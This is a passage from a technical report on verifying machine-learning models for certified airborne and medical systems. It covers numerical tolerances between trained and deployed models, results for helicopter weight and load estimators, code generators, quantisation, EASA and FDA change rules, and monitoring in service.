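| SL2 | Order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exp | Processor instructions and use of registers |
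| SL3 | Instructions, registers, memory and rounding rule | Nothing that affects the result |

For example, an 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. At SL0, 127 + 1 is 128, but at SL1 the developer has to specify whether the result stays at 127, wraps round to −128 or causes an error.

A higher level makes the outputs agree more closely but takes more work. The ONNX exchange format is roughly at SL0. According to Valot and colleagues, some of its operator definitions lack critical details, and it does not define what happens when a value falls outside a number format's range. A training framework, by contrast, fixes everything down to SL3 when it runs. Exporting a model to ONNX can therefore lose details, and the software that builds the inference model has to supply its own.

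Valot and colleagues consider SL3 reached when both models give identical outputs for every sample in a data set. This criterion is easier to check than identical instructions but weaker, because two programs that add numbers in different orders could agree on the whole data set and still differ on an input outside it.

### From a performance margin to a tolerance

The trained model meets a performance limit with some margin. The developer reserves part of this margin for implementation errors and calculates η, the largest output difference that cannot exceed the reserved amount. Engineers then run the trained model and its copy on the target with the same inputs and check that their outputs for each input differ by at most η.

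For the maximum error, the calculation uses the triangle inequality. If *y* is the correct answer, f(x) the trained model's output and g(x) the inference model's, then

|g(x) − y| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y|

The helicopter weight estimator in the study has a maximum error of 0.55 and a limit of 1.0, so η can be at most 0.45. (The published value is 0.44, presumably because the team used unrounded figures.)

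The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Averaging the same inequality over all samples shows that the inference model's mean absolute error exceeds the trained model's by at most η. The trained model's value is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, which gives

η ≤ 0.07 − 0.053 = 0.017

Squared errors are harder to handle. If the trained model's error on a sample is *d* and the implementation adds an error *e*, the new squared error is

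(d + e)² = d² + 2de + e²

The last term is at most η². For the middle one, the cross term, Valot and colleagues use the trained model's bias, which is the average of its errors with their signs. Their budget for the mean squared error is

η² + 2η · |bias|

To get R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the model explains, they divide this expression by the variance of the correct answers (their average squared distance from the mean). An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means the model does no better than always giving the mean.

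Classifiers have no such formula. Valot and colleagues suggest shifting the trained model's scores by various values of η, recording the worst accuracy for each in a table, and using the table to find the tolerance. They propose the same approach for object detectors, where the score depends on how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one. Suppose the correct box measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box shares one corner with it but measures only 90 by 90, giving an overlap of 81%. If the inference model moves the opposite corner inwards by 2 pixels in each direction, the overlap falls to 77%. With a threshold of 80%, a correct detection becomes a miss. Valot and colleagues did not test the method on a classifier or a detector.

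The method divides the work between two teams. The data scientists need the correct answers to set the tolerance, but the implementation team needs only the tolerance, the inputs and the trained model's outputs. Because the implementation team's comparison doesn't need correct answers, engineers can add any number of noisy or unusual inputs to it. They would then measure η on disturbed inputs, which is necessary to argue that the trained model's stability carries over to the inference model.

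### Results for two helicopter models

The weight estimator is a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. It reads 20 inputs at 16 time steps and returns one number. Valot and colleagues calculated tolerances for eight performance measures on 4,288 samples. The tightest tolerance was 0.008, for R². The trained model's R² was 0.841, and the required value was 0.83.

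None of the open-source code generators they considered supported this kind of network, so they rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool for designing safety-critical software. They then generated C code from that design and ran it on an NXP T1042 embedded processor. To study other number formats, they used a modified ONNX Runtime on an Intel server.

The second model estimates mechanical loads on a helicopter and has three fully connected layers. Its tightest tolerance on 2,000 samples was 0.015. For this model, the team could use two existing code generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, and the code from both gave the same maximum difference on the T1042.

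| Version | Platform | Weight: largest difference | Reported result (limit 0.008) | Loads: largest difference | Reported result (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Server | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass |
| 32-bit, generated C code | T1042 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Server | 0.003 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
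| bfloat16 | Server | 0.02 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail |
| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| 14-bit integers | Server | 0.002 | Pass | 0.01 | Fail |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | Fail | 0.03 | Fail |
| 10-bit integers | Server | 0.03 | Fail | 0.1 | Fail |

Changing the number format affected the results far more than changing the processor. On the T1042, the weight estimator's largest difference from the trained model was less than 1/11,000 of the tolerance. The 64-bit version was hardly any closer to the trained model than the 32-bit version, because the trained model uses 32-bit arithmetic and a more accurate calculation does not reproduce its rounding.

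Only the 32-bit versions ran on the embedded processor, the T1042, and the team compiled them without optimisation. The other rows come from a server, so they show the effect of the number format there but not how an optimised 16-bit program would behave on the T1042.

Two results for the load estimator are inconsistent. The table lists the largest differences for bfloat16 and 14-bit integers as 0.01, which is below the tolerance of 0.015, but marks both as failures. This may be because the table cuts off digits instead of rounding them, so that 0.019 would appear as 0.01.

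### Problems with the squared-error tolerance

A more serious weakness in the budget for squared errors is that the appendix bounds the cross term by the bias without stating that this is valid only if the implementation's errors are uncorrelated with the trained model's. For example, if the trained model's errors on two samples are +0.05 and −0.05, the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 0.0025. If the implementation adds +0.01 to the first error and −0.01 to the second, the mean squared error rises by 0.0011, to 0.0036, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.0001.

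Ordinary rounding is probably almost uncorrelated with the model's errors, but clipping may be correlated with them. For example, a model that already underestimates heavy loads would underestimate them further if quantisation clipped its largest values.

A bound that holds for any implementation error uses the mean absolute error instead of the bias. In the two-sample example, it gives 0.01² + 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0011, which is exactly the observed rise. For the weight estimator, the bias is 0.017 in size. Before the division by the variance, the published R² tolerance of 0.008 corresponds to a budget of

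0.008² + 2 × 0.008 × 0.017 = 0.000336

The variance depends only on the correct answers, so it stays the same whichever bound the developer uses. With the mean absolute error of 0.053 in place of the bias, the tolerance has to satisfy

η² + 2 × 0.053 × η ≤ 0.000336

which gives about 0.003. The FP16 version, with a largest difference of 0.003, is then marginal, and the rounded figures do not show whether it passes. The generated C code still passes easily. For the load estimator, the same correction reduces the tolerance from 0.015 to about 0.003. Bfloat16 and 14-bit integers then fail, as reported, while FP16 and 16-bit integers still pass.

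A version that fails this stricter test may still meet the R² limit, because R² would fall below the limit only if nearly every sample deviated by the full amount in the most harmful direction. A developer who has the correct answers can check this for the test set by calculating R² from the inference model's own outputs.

The weight estimator's tolerance for the mean percentage error is 0.009 relative to the model's output, but the team compared absolute differences with a single limit of 0.008. A mean absolute error of 0.053 and a mean percentage error of 7.9% suggest a typical output of about 0.67, so the relative tolerance would be about 0.006 in absolute terms, which is stricter than 0.008. This probably doesn't change the team's results, because the versions that passed had differences of 0.003 or less.

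Valot and colleagues say they compared outputs only on the test set, for simplicity, and leave a sound proof of the tolerance to future research. They suggest stating a maximum probability that a difference exceeds the tolerance. They also doubt that the test data, on which EASA's objective IMP-08 relies, are sufficient or even appropriate for verifying an implementation. By the 3/n rule, 4,288 independent samples without a violation would limit the frequency of violations to about 1 in 1,400. Samples from the same flight are unlikely to be independent, so the real limit may be higher.

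### A follow-up with exact replication

The team described the 2025 method as a way to avoid the "quite hard constraint" of bit-exact replication. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, the team (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) imposed that constraint on a new version of the weight estimator, requiring the deployed model's output to be identical to the trained model's.

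A helicopter has no sensor for its total weight, so crews use a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, fuel, crew and payload. The new model estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, taken at 25 time steps. The team assumes development assurance level C, the strictest level that the first issue of ED-324 will cover.

Before implementing the network, the engineers replaced its sigmoid functions, which use exponentials, with simpler "clamps" that limit a value to between 0 and 1. They did this to make the network faster and to keep intermediate values within known ranges. The change probably also made exact replication easier, since a clamp only compares numbers, while different libraries may approximate an exponential differently. But it changes the function the network computes, and the team notes that the network may need further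 training to regain its accuracy.

They then compared nine builds with the trained model on 2,110 test samples. The builds covered two processors, the T1042 and a Texas Instruments TMS570, with several compilers and settings. Eight gave exactly the same outputs as the model. The ninth, compiled with Wind River's Diab compiler for the T1042, differed because the compiler used fused multiply-add instructions. A compiler option that enforces strict floating-point arithmetic turned these off, and the ninth build's outputs then matched too.

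Four of the eight matching builds use 16-bit integers, which generally cannot reproduce 32-bit floating-point results. In the 2025 study, the two differed by up to 0.0004. The integer builds were therefore probably compared with a quantised version of the trained model, but the paper does not specify the reference.

On the test set, the trained model's average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight (limit 3%), and its R² was 84.9% (minimum 80%). Because the deployed model produced identical outputs, Valot and colleagues count these results as evidence for it too. This reasoning is exact for the tested samples, but for other inputs it depends on the outputs still matching. Testing 2,110 independent samples would limit the frequency of mismatches only to about 1 in 700.

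The follow-up also has a narrow stability requirement. If every input changes by the smallest step the number format can represent, the normalised output must change by less than 0.001, which would be 4 kg if the empty and maximum weights differed by 4,000 kg. This tests sensitivity to rounding, but EASA's stability objectives also concern sensor noise, which is usually much larger than one step.

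The requirement applies to every possible input, but the engineers tested it only on samples. They used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new sets from the measured results, to estimate an upper limit with 99% confidence. Bootstrapping can estimate how much an average might vary, but it cannot produce a larger change than the largest one measured, so it would miss a single very sensitive input outside the samples.

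The team used interval bound propagation, the method shown earlier with the two-neuron network, to prove that the intermediate values in each layer fit the chosen number format. This rules out overflow for all inputs within the specified ranges, which no number of sample comparisons could do.

### Code generators

A code generator turns a model description into source code, usually in C. Engineers can review this code and compile it with a conventional compiler, so the result fits the established process for airborne software better than a large machine-learning runtime does.

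*ACETONE* describes one such generator for feed-forward networks, in which data flow in one direction without loops. Its developers designed it to preserve the trained model's semantics and to let engineers calculate the longest time the code can take to run. The generated code can preserve those semantics without matching the trained model bit for bit, and in the 2025 load-estimator test the two differed by up to 7 × 10⁻⁷.

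The original ACETONE generates code for a single processor core. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues treat dividing the work among several cores as a scheduling problem. Fixing the schedule in advance should help keep the results repeatable, as long as the schedule also sets the order in which the cores combine partial sums. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends NNEF, another exchange format, so that developers can record in the model description how they distribute the calculation and can trace each change back to the trained model.

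According to DATE's *Performance first, trust later?*, a conference abstract, the open-source Aidge toolchain includes the ACETONE approach. The German company emmtrix offers another generator. In *New Milestone* (2026), the company claims that the generator passes about 98% of the official ONNX tests, roughly the same as ONNX's own reference implementation. A developer whose model uses an operator from the failed 2% of tests needs to investigate it. The tests give evidence about individual operators, so even a perfect score would not show that a particular network agrees with its trained version.

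A code generator can also introduce errors into the software. Cima and colleagues explain that the existing airborne software standard requires a developer to qualify a tool if it replaces part of the process and nobody verifies its output. The follow-up team used a qualified generator for the SCADE design, so they omitted the low-level tests of the generated code. The qualification covers only the step from the SCADE design to C, so an engineer still had to compare the design with the ONNX description by inspection.

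### A safety profile for ONNX

Code generators can work reliably only from an unambiguous description. In *SONNX*, Jenn describes a working group preparing a safety-related profile of ONNX, a restricted and more precisely defined version for certification. Critical Software, a member company, lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research organisation CEA among the other participants.

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a software repository that grew out of SONNX, uses formal proofs to verify a small set of operators. If a developer builds a network entirely from these operators, the remaining sources of error include the connections between them, the weights, the compiler and the hardware.

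In the follow-up, Valot and colleagues call the profile promising. Their main objections are that it is a proprietary format few machine-learning developers use, and that its strict definitions prevent hardware-specific optimisations and make the code much slower. They add that it will be useful only if qualified tools support it. Valot is also listed as an author of the SONNX paper they criticise, so the objections come partly from inside the project. For the weight estimator, the team used ordinary ONNX to pass the model on and defined the exact algorithm in SCADE.

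The objection about speed is weaker for a small model on a simple processor. The weight estimator had a time limit of 1 millisecond, and the team reports that speed was not a problem. A camera-based detector that needs trillions of operations per second might not meet its deadline without hardware-specific optimisations.

### Faults in model converters

A converter has to translate the trained model into ONNX before a code generator can start. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examines past failures of the converters that translate PyTorch and TensorFlow models into ONNX. This followed a survey in which about half the respondents said they used ONNX.

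Changes to ONNX itself are one source of risk. By 2023, its operator set had gone through 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates to existing operators. If the converter writes an operator according to one version and the code generator reads it according to another, both may run without an error message but produce different results.

The Airbus and ONERA team also found that it always had to modify the exported ONNX file before a code generator would accept it. Valot and colleagues warn that someone has to review the models before and after conversion to establish that they are equivalent, unless the conversion tool is qualified or has a sufficient service history.

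Cima and colleagues also suggest that, when a converter works in both directions, developers convert the model to the new format and back, then compare the result with the original. This can expose missing layers or altered settings, but it can miss a mistake that the return conversion reverses. For example, if both conversions swap two image dimensions, the restored model will look correct even though the converted one is wrong. Running the original and converted models on the same inputs would reveal this mistake unless the images are symmetrical.

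ED-324 is also expected to require a comparison of the complete implementation with the trained model. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, engineers have to integrate the individual items before they can verify how faithfully the implementation follows the model.

### Decisions changed by quantisation

The two helicopter models return numbers, so the 2025 study could not count changed classifications. But systems often turn such numbers into decisions. For example, a system might give an alert when the normalised weight exceeds 0.95. The bfloat16 version differed from the trained model by up to 0.02, so it could change this decision whenever the trained model's estimate is between 0.93 and 0.97. If estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, that range would contain 4% of flights. For the generated 32-bit code, the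 corresponding range would contain about 1.4 flights in a million.

Average accuracy can hide such changes, just as failure rates can, so the developer should compare the two models' answers one by one and look at those that became wrong. If most of them come from dusk images, quantisation has created a weakness on those images.

The developer can also find the inputs at risk before running the quantised model on the target. If every score stays within 0.05 of the original, an answer can change only where the decision margin is 0.1 or less. If 150 of 10,000 test images have margins that small, at most 150 answers can change. To measure the 0.05 limit, the developer must at least simulate the quantised arithmetic, and scores may change by more than this on images outside the test set.

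The method of quantisation also matters. Cima and colleagues describe two alternatives to static quantisation. One of them, dynamic quantisation, recalculates the range of values for each input. This avoids relying on a fixed data set but takes extra time, and one unusually large value can widen the range and make the steps coarser for all the others.

Quantisation-aware training simulates the loss of precision while the model is still learning, so the weights can adapt to it. Cima and colleagues recommend quantising during training where quantisation needs additional training steps. This usually loses less accuracy than quantising afterwards. It also simplifies the comparison, because the developer can treat the quantised model as the trained model, verify it, and then require the target to reproduce its integer results exactly.

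### Exact replication or a tolerance

Bit-exact replication preserves every property of the trained model, including those nobody listed. If the outputs are identical for all inputs, so are the stability, the accuracy and the behaviour near a decision boundary, where no tolerance above zero can guarantee the same classification. The developer doesn't need a separate budget for each performance measure, and the cross-term problem disappears.

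Exact comparison is also better at finding faults. The weight estimator's tolerance was 0.008, but correct 32-bit code differed by only 7 × 10⁻⁷. A wrong constant that changed some outputs by 0.002 would pass even the stricter limit of 0.003, although the change would be thousands of times larger than rounding can explain. An exact comparison would detect it, just as it detected the fused multiply-add instructions in the follow-up.

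The main argument against exact replication is the effort it takes. Valot and colleagues point out that reconstructing every operation of a training framework is laborious and must be redone when the framework changes. They cite an earlier exact implementation of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that took a lot of work for this reason. On a GPU with proprietary libraries, the developer may not even be able to determine the order of operations.

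Requiring exact replication can also rule out a more accurate implementation. The trained model's outputs contain rounding errors, so reproducing them does not necessarily bring an implementation closer to the mathematical function. For example, fused multiply-add instructions are often more accurate than separate multiply and add instructions, but the follow-up team had to turn them off to match the trained model.

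A tolerance allows for such differences and lets the developer choose a processor and number format to suit the device. But it protects only the properties used to derive it. A tolerance based on R² keeps the overall fit acceptable, but a weight alert on a particular flight may still change. A tolerance also requires a performance margin, which the trained model may not have.

Cima and colleagues describe a third option, which is to measure performance directly on the target and derive the statistical guarantees from those results. This would suit the FAA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed product. Cima and colleagues would still have the developer analyse differences between the trained model and its copy on the target.

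A developer could also combine the two kinds of comparison by writing a reference program with a fixed number format and order of operations. The program's output would have to match the training framework's within a tolerance, and the target would have to reproduce the program's output exactly. The target would then not need to copy the training framework's internal calculations, but any difference from the reference program would still indicate a fault or an unintended change. The follow-up suggests that the exact comparison is practical for a small network on a conventional processor. For a large vision model on a GPU, the developer may have to use a tolerance in both steps. Engineers should then investigate any difference above a much smaller threshold, based on expected rounding, even if it is within the tolerance.

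## Documenting the evidence and renewing it after a change

Authorities review a developer's records and don't usually repeat its proofs, tests and comparisons, so the file has to show which model the developer tested, on which machine and against which limits. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA lists robustness testing, performance monitoring, configuration control and a clear link to the safety assessment among the evidence it expects. It also wants evidence about the data and the learning process, because a model's behaviour depends on both.

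### Contents of the evidence file

Under CM-01, the configuration management objective in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, the applicant identifies each item, gives it a version, controls changes to it and archives it for a set period. EASA expects these items to include the collected data, the training, validation and test sets used for the frozen model, and the tools that transformed the data. It also asks for reproducibility, so an engineer should be able to repeat a result from the archive years later.

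The target platform needs an equally exact description. Given the causes of numerical differences described earlier, it should include:

- the processor model and the number of cores in use
- the operating system, drivers and mathematical libraries, with their versions
- the compiler, its version and every option
- the number format and the batch size
- the compiled engine itself, since a second build from the same model may add numbers in a different order

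For each transformation after training, the evidence file records the tool, its version and settings, and the check that followed. It also identifies the input and output files by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the inference engine file in the aircraft has the same hash as the one in the test report, the two are almost certainly identical.

A reviewer needs to know the size of each perturbation, the measurement or specification that size is based on, and where in the signal chain the developer added the perturbation. The reviewer also needs the random seed to reproduce the noise exactly. The developer should set and date the acceptance limits before the first test run.

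The documentation needs to give the number of tests and failures in each region of the ODD, because a good overall result can hide a weak region, as in the earlier dusk example.

EASA also asks the applicant to justify discrepancies in the results, under LM-16 for the trained model and IMP-12 for the inference model. Unlike LM-16, IMP-12 does not include a check that the stability evidence covers the whole ODD. A reviewer may therefore have to ask the developer where in the ODD they tested the inference model's stability.

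Finally, the file should connect the limits to the safety assessment. In the earlier runway example, the tolerance was 0.25 metres. To check whether that is strict enough, a reviewer also needs to know the total change the system can accept, the trained model's share of that total, and the hazard the limit is meant to prevent.

### The weight estimator's public record

The helicopter weight estimator from the previous section is one of the best-documented public examples. The table compares the contents of an evidence file with the 2026 implementation paper by Valot and colleagues. A companion paper covers the data and training.

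| Part of the file | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, inputs and limits on the weights | Identifier of the frozen version |
| Test data | Number of samples and separation from the training data | Collection and preparation (left to the companion paper) |
| Platform | Processors, clock speeds, compilers and main options | Compiler versions |
| Transformations | Export, redesign in SCADE, code generation and extraction of the weights | Whether the model needed retraining after its activation functions changed |
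| Perturbations | A change of one numerical step in every input | Sensor noise |
| Acceptance limits | Accuracy, stability, exact replication and running time | Derivation from a safety assessment |
| Results | Figures for the whole test set | Results by region of the ODD |
| Discrepancies | Cause of the one mismatch between builds | None known |
| Safety assessment | An assumed assurance level, C | The assessment itself |
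| Timing | Measured running time | Worst-case running time |
| Service | A recording function in the design | The monitoring requirements |

A conference paper does not have to contain a whole certification file, and the team states that it left several of these subjects out of scope. But a reviewer would still have to request a lot of missing information.

One gap is that "the weight estimator" refers to two different models. The model that Valot and colleagues tested in 2025 has three recurrent layers, while the 2026 model has one and takes different inputs, so results for one model are not evidence about the other.

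Another problem concerns units. The 2026 team calculated that it needed at least 1,811 test samples to know the average error to within 5%, and it had 2,110. The formula divides the spread of the errors, 0.05, by the average error. A result of 1,811 implies an average error of about 0.06, but the published figure is 0.019, which would require more than 18,000 samples. The team probably divided the published average by the maximum take-off weight, and the other figures by the smaller range between empty and maximum weight. If so, the calculation is correct, but a reviewer could not confirm it without knowing the scale of each number.

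The team also made the model easier to update by storing its weights as a "parameter data item", a category in the airborne software standard for data that influence a program without changing its executable code. Engineers can retrain the network and replace only the data file. The code has to work with any weights the file might contain, so the team limits the overall magnitude of each weight matrix to its value before training and checks every new set of weights against this limit.

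The limit prevents overflow in the calculation, so the developer can reuse the evidence about the code after retraining. The developer still has to repeat the accuracy and stability tests, because the limit doesn't guarantee that the new weights are accurate or that the new function is stable.

### What a change reopens

When an applicant wants to reuse an approved model, EASA first asks for an impact assessment (objective RU-01). The applicant compares the old and new uses, including their ODDs, performance requirements and development levels. Table 4 of Issue 02 lists which objectives apply again after four kinds of change.

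| Change | EASA's example | New data work | Learning objectives that apply again | Implementation objectives that apply again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Yes | LM-04 to LM-15 | IMP-02 to IMP-11 |
| Application | An aircraft detector has to detect drones | Yes | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| Development environment | The developer updates the model with a newer training framework | No | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
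| Inference platform | The model moves to new hardware or a new software architecture | No | None | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |

For a new inference platform, the applicant can take credit for the earlier data collection and training. The evidence on the trained model's stability also remains valid, because the weights and the function are the same. The applicant has to set the tolerances again, analyse the new platform and verify the inference model's stability on it.

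Moving to a newer training framework requires renewing more of the evidence. If the developer retrains the model, the weights change and every stability result for the old weights no longer applies, though the old data sets remain usable. Table 4 has no exception for a developer who only exports the old weights with a newer framework, although identical weights and outputs would presumably satisfy many of the learning objectives.

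An entry of "No change expected" in Table 4 may also turn out to be wrong. Suppose the old processor used 32-bit floating-point numbers and the new one is fast enough only with 8-bit integers. Because EASA treats quantisation as part of the learning process, the applicant would have to reopen at least some learning objectives, even though the change began with the hardware. Three objectives that check the completeness of the verification, including LM-16 and IMP-12, apply after every change.

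EASA has no separate category for library or compiler updates on the target. Such updates fit best under the inference platform, so changing a single compiler option could mean revisiting as many objectives as changing the processor. For the weight estimator, one compiler option determined whether a build matched the trained model. Comparing the outputs of the old and updated builds exactly reduces the work. If they are bit-identical for every test input, including the disturbed ones, all earlier results for those inputs still hold. The applicant would still have to argue that the builds also agree on untested inputs.

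The evidence has other gaps when the model comes from a supplier. If the buyer converts the model for the target platform, LM-12 (stability of the trained model) and all the IMP objectives apply. If the supplier delivers a finished inference model, such as a library, EASA drops LM-12 and IMP-01 to IMP-05 but keeps IMP-06 to IMP-11. The buyer then has to show that the conversion preserved the model's properties, possibly without access to the original model. LM-02, under which applicants normally set stability limits, does not apply in either case, so the limits have to come from the system's requirements.

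### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, lets the manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

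Under the FDA's 2025 guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan can cover a hardware change. In one of the guidance's examples, the plan for a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions includes extending it to more phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. For a nodule-measuring model, a manufacturer could list a second family of graphics processors in the plan. The protocol might require the manufacturer to rerun the model on 5,000 stored scans using the new processor, confirm that every diameter is within 0.1 mm of the old result, and repeat the noise tests against the original limits.

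Library updates are harder to describe beforehand. The manufacturer could name the library and the tests, but the FDA expects specific modifications, and "any future version" is too vague. Many updates won't need a plan, because they can't significantly affect the device. For those, the manufacturer records its reasons in its own files, along with supporting evidence, which the same comparison of outputs can provide.

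### A software upgrade outside the model

A plan covers changes the manufacturer makes, but other companies' equipment can change too. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) reported such a case in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*. They ran a commercial AI reader on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened by a regional UK programme between April 2016 and March 2019. The reader scores each case, and a score above a threshold means the woman should return for further tests.

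With the threshold set in advance, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of the women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. Adjusting the threshold to the site reduced the AI's rate to 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues found that the AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, so they set a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 (91.4%) of the 303 women whose cancers the screening had detected.

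The study was retrospective, so the AI's errors affected no patient's care, and it covered only one region and one AI product. But it is strong evidence that an unchanged model can behave very differently after an upgrade elsewhere in the system. Comparing the trained model with the inference model would not have revealed the problem, because both would have given the new images the same high scores. A test with random pixel noise might also have missed it, since new image processing alters all the pixels systematically.

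A later study, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023), tested a way to correct a model's scores after a change of scanner or image-processing software. The method needs only a limited number of new images and no diagnoses. It maps the new scores so that their distribution matches the old one. For example, if 10% of women used to score above 0.7 and 10% now score above 0.8, a new score of 0.8 becomes 0.7. The method preserved the expected sensitivity and specificity under several realistic changes in mammography.

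Matching distributions assumes that the patients are similar. If the proportion with cancer has really risen, a simple version of the correction would hide part of the increase. Using the correction in service would also change the device's output, so a US manufacturer might have to include it in a change control plan.

### Checks in service

A device can check itself at start-up by running the model on stored reference inputs and comparing the outputs with those of the verified build. This tests the library as well as the weights. The weight estimator's power-on test compares a checksum of the weights with a stored value, so it would reveal a damaged weight but not a changed library.

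If the device is deterministic, its outputs should be compared bit for bit. Suppose a library update changes one label in 1,000. If the device compares only labels, 50 reference images have about a 5% chance of revealing the update. But if the update also changes the last digits of most outputs, as different GPUs did in the experiments of Cooper and colleagues, a bitwise comparison will probably reveal it with a single image.

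A replay tests only the calculations that the stored inputs trigger, so the developer should include inputs at the ends of the permitted ranges, where clipping may occur, and inputs with small decision margins. A replay also bypasses the sensor and any processing before the model, so the AI in the mammography case would have passed a replay every morning, before and after the upgrade.

Monitoring the distribution of outputs could have detected that upgrade. Suppose an AI reader normally recalls 13 women in 100. Chance alone will rarely raise that number above 23. If the rate triples to 39%, the monitor will almost certainly raise an alarm within the first 100 women. Small shifts take much longer to detect. A rise from 13% to 14% equals three standard deviations only after about 10,200 women, more than half a year's work for a service the size of the one in the study.

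A monitor of this kind has other blind spots:

- **Changes that cancel out.** If the model starts to miss some cancers and recalls the same number of healthy women instead, the recall rate stays the same.
- **Changes in the population.** A higher rate could come from the model, the scanner or the women, so someone has to investigate each alarm.
- **Rare events.** A traffic detector reports an empty sky most of the time, and missing one glider hardly changes its statistics.

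The weight estimator's design includes a third check, which marks the output as invalid when the inputs leave the ODD. The rules for this check can combine several parameters, such as speed and altitude, but they would not detect new image processing that kept every pixel within its usual range. The operator has to compare a sample of the answers with the truth to find out whether they are still correct. This can take years in cancer screening, because some cancers become apparent only between appointments.

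### What the public can see

Most evidence files are confidential, so outsiders depend on summaries. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. The evaluations of 126 devices were entirely retrospective, and the summaries for 93 reported no multi-site evaluation. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices authorised up to 2023, and found that only 46.1% of the summaries gave detailed results from performance studies.

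Both audits focused on clinical studies and patient groups, and their main results do not include how many manufacturers disclosed repeatability or the processor and software they had tested. Evaluation at several sites often involves different scanners, so its absence suggests that public evidence on reproducibility is limited. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the summaries contain.

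Aviation has a closely watched case in Daedalean's visual traffic-detection system. It uses cameras to warn pilots about nearby aircraft, including gliders that transmit no position. The company is seeking approval at assurance level C from both EASA and the FAA for an aeroplane version, PilotEye, and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. Its expected date has moved several times:

- An early roadmap from Daedalean gave 2023.
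- Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported a target of year-end or early 2025.
- AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025) gave the end of 2025.
- A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* attributes to EASA's AI programme manager the view that approval might come early in 2026.

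Neither EASA nor Daedalean appears to have announced an approval by early October 2026. In February, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* still stated that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be approved before traffic detection. The Dutch drone manufacturer Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January and said that the civil aviation work would continue.

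Little is public about the system's stability. In AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the company's chief executive says that the networks are fixed and that the same input always produces the same output. A deterministic detector can still lose a glider when noise changes one pixel, and this risk matters because the system has to recognise objects only a few pixels wide. According to AOPA, the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but its performance falls as visibility gets worse. The article doesn't give the size of these disturbances, a failure rate, or a tolerance for differences between the trained model and the inference model.

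The system had passed two of its four certification audits when AOPA described it in 2025, and the third was due to begin that summer. For airborne software, the first two audits normally cover planning and development and the third covers verification, so the authorities had probably not finished reviewing the stability results by then.
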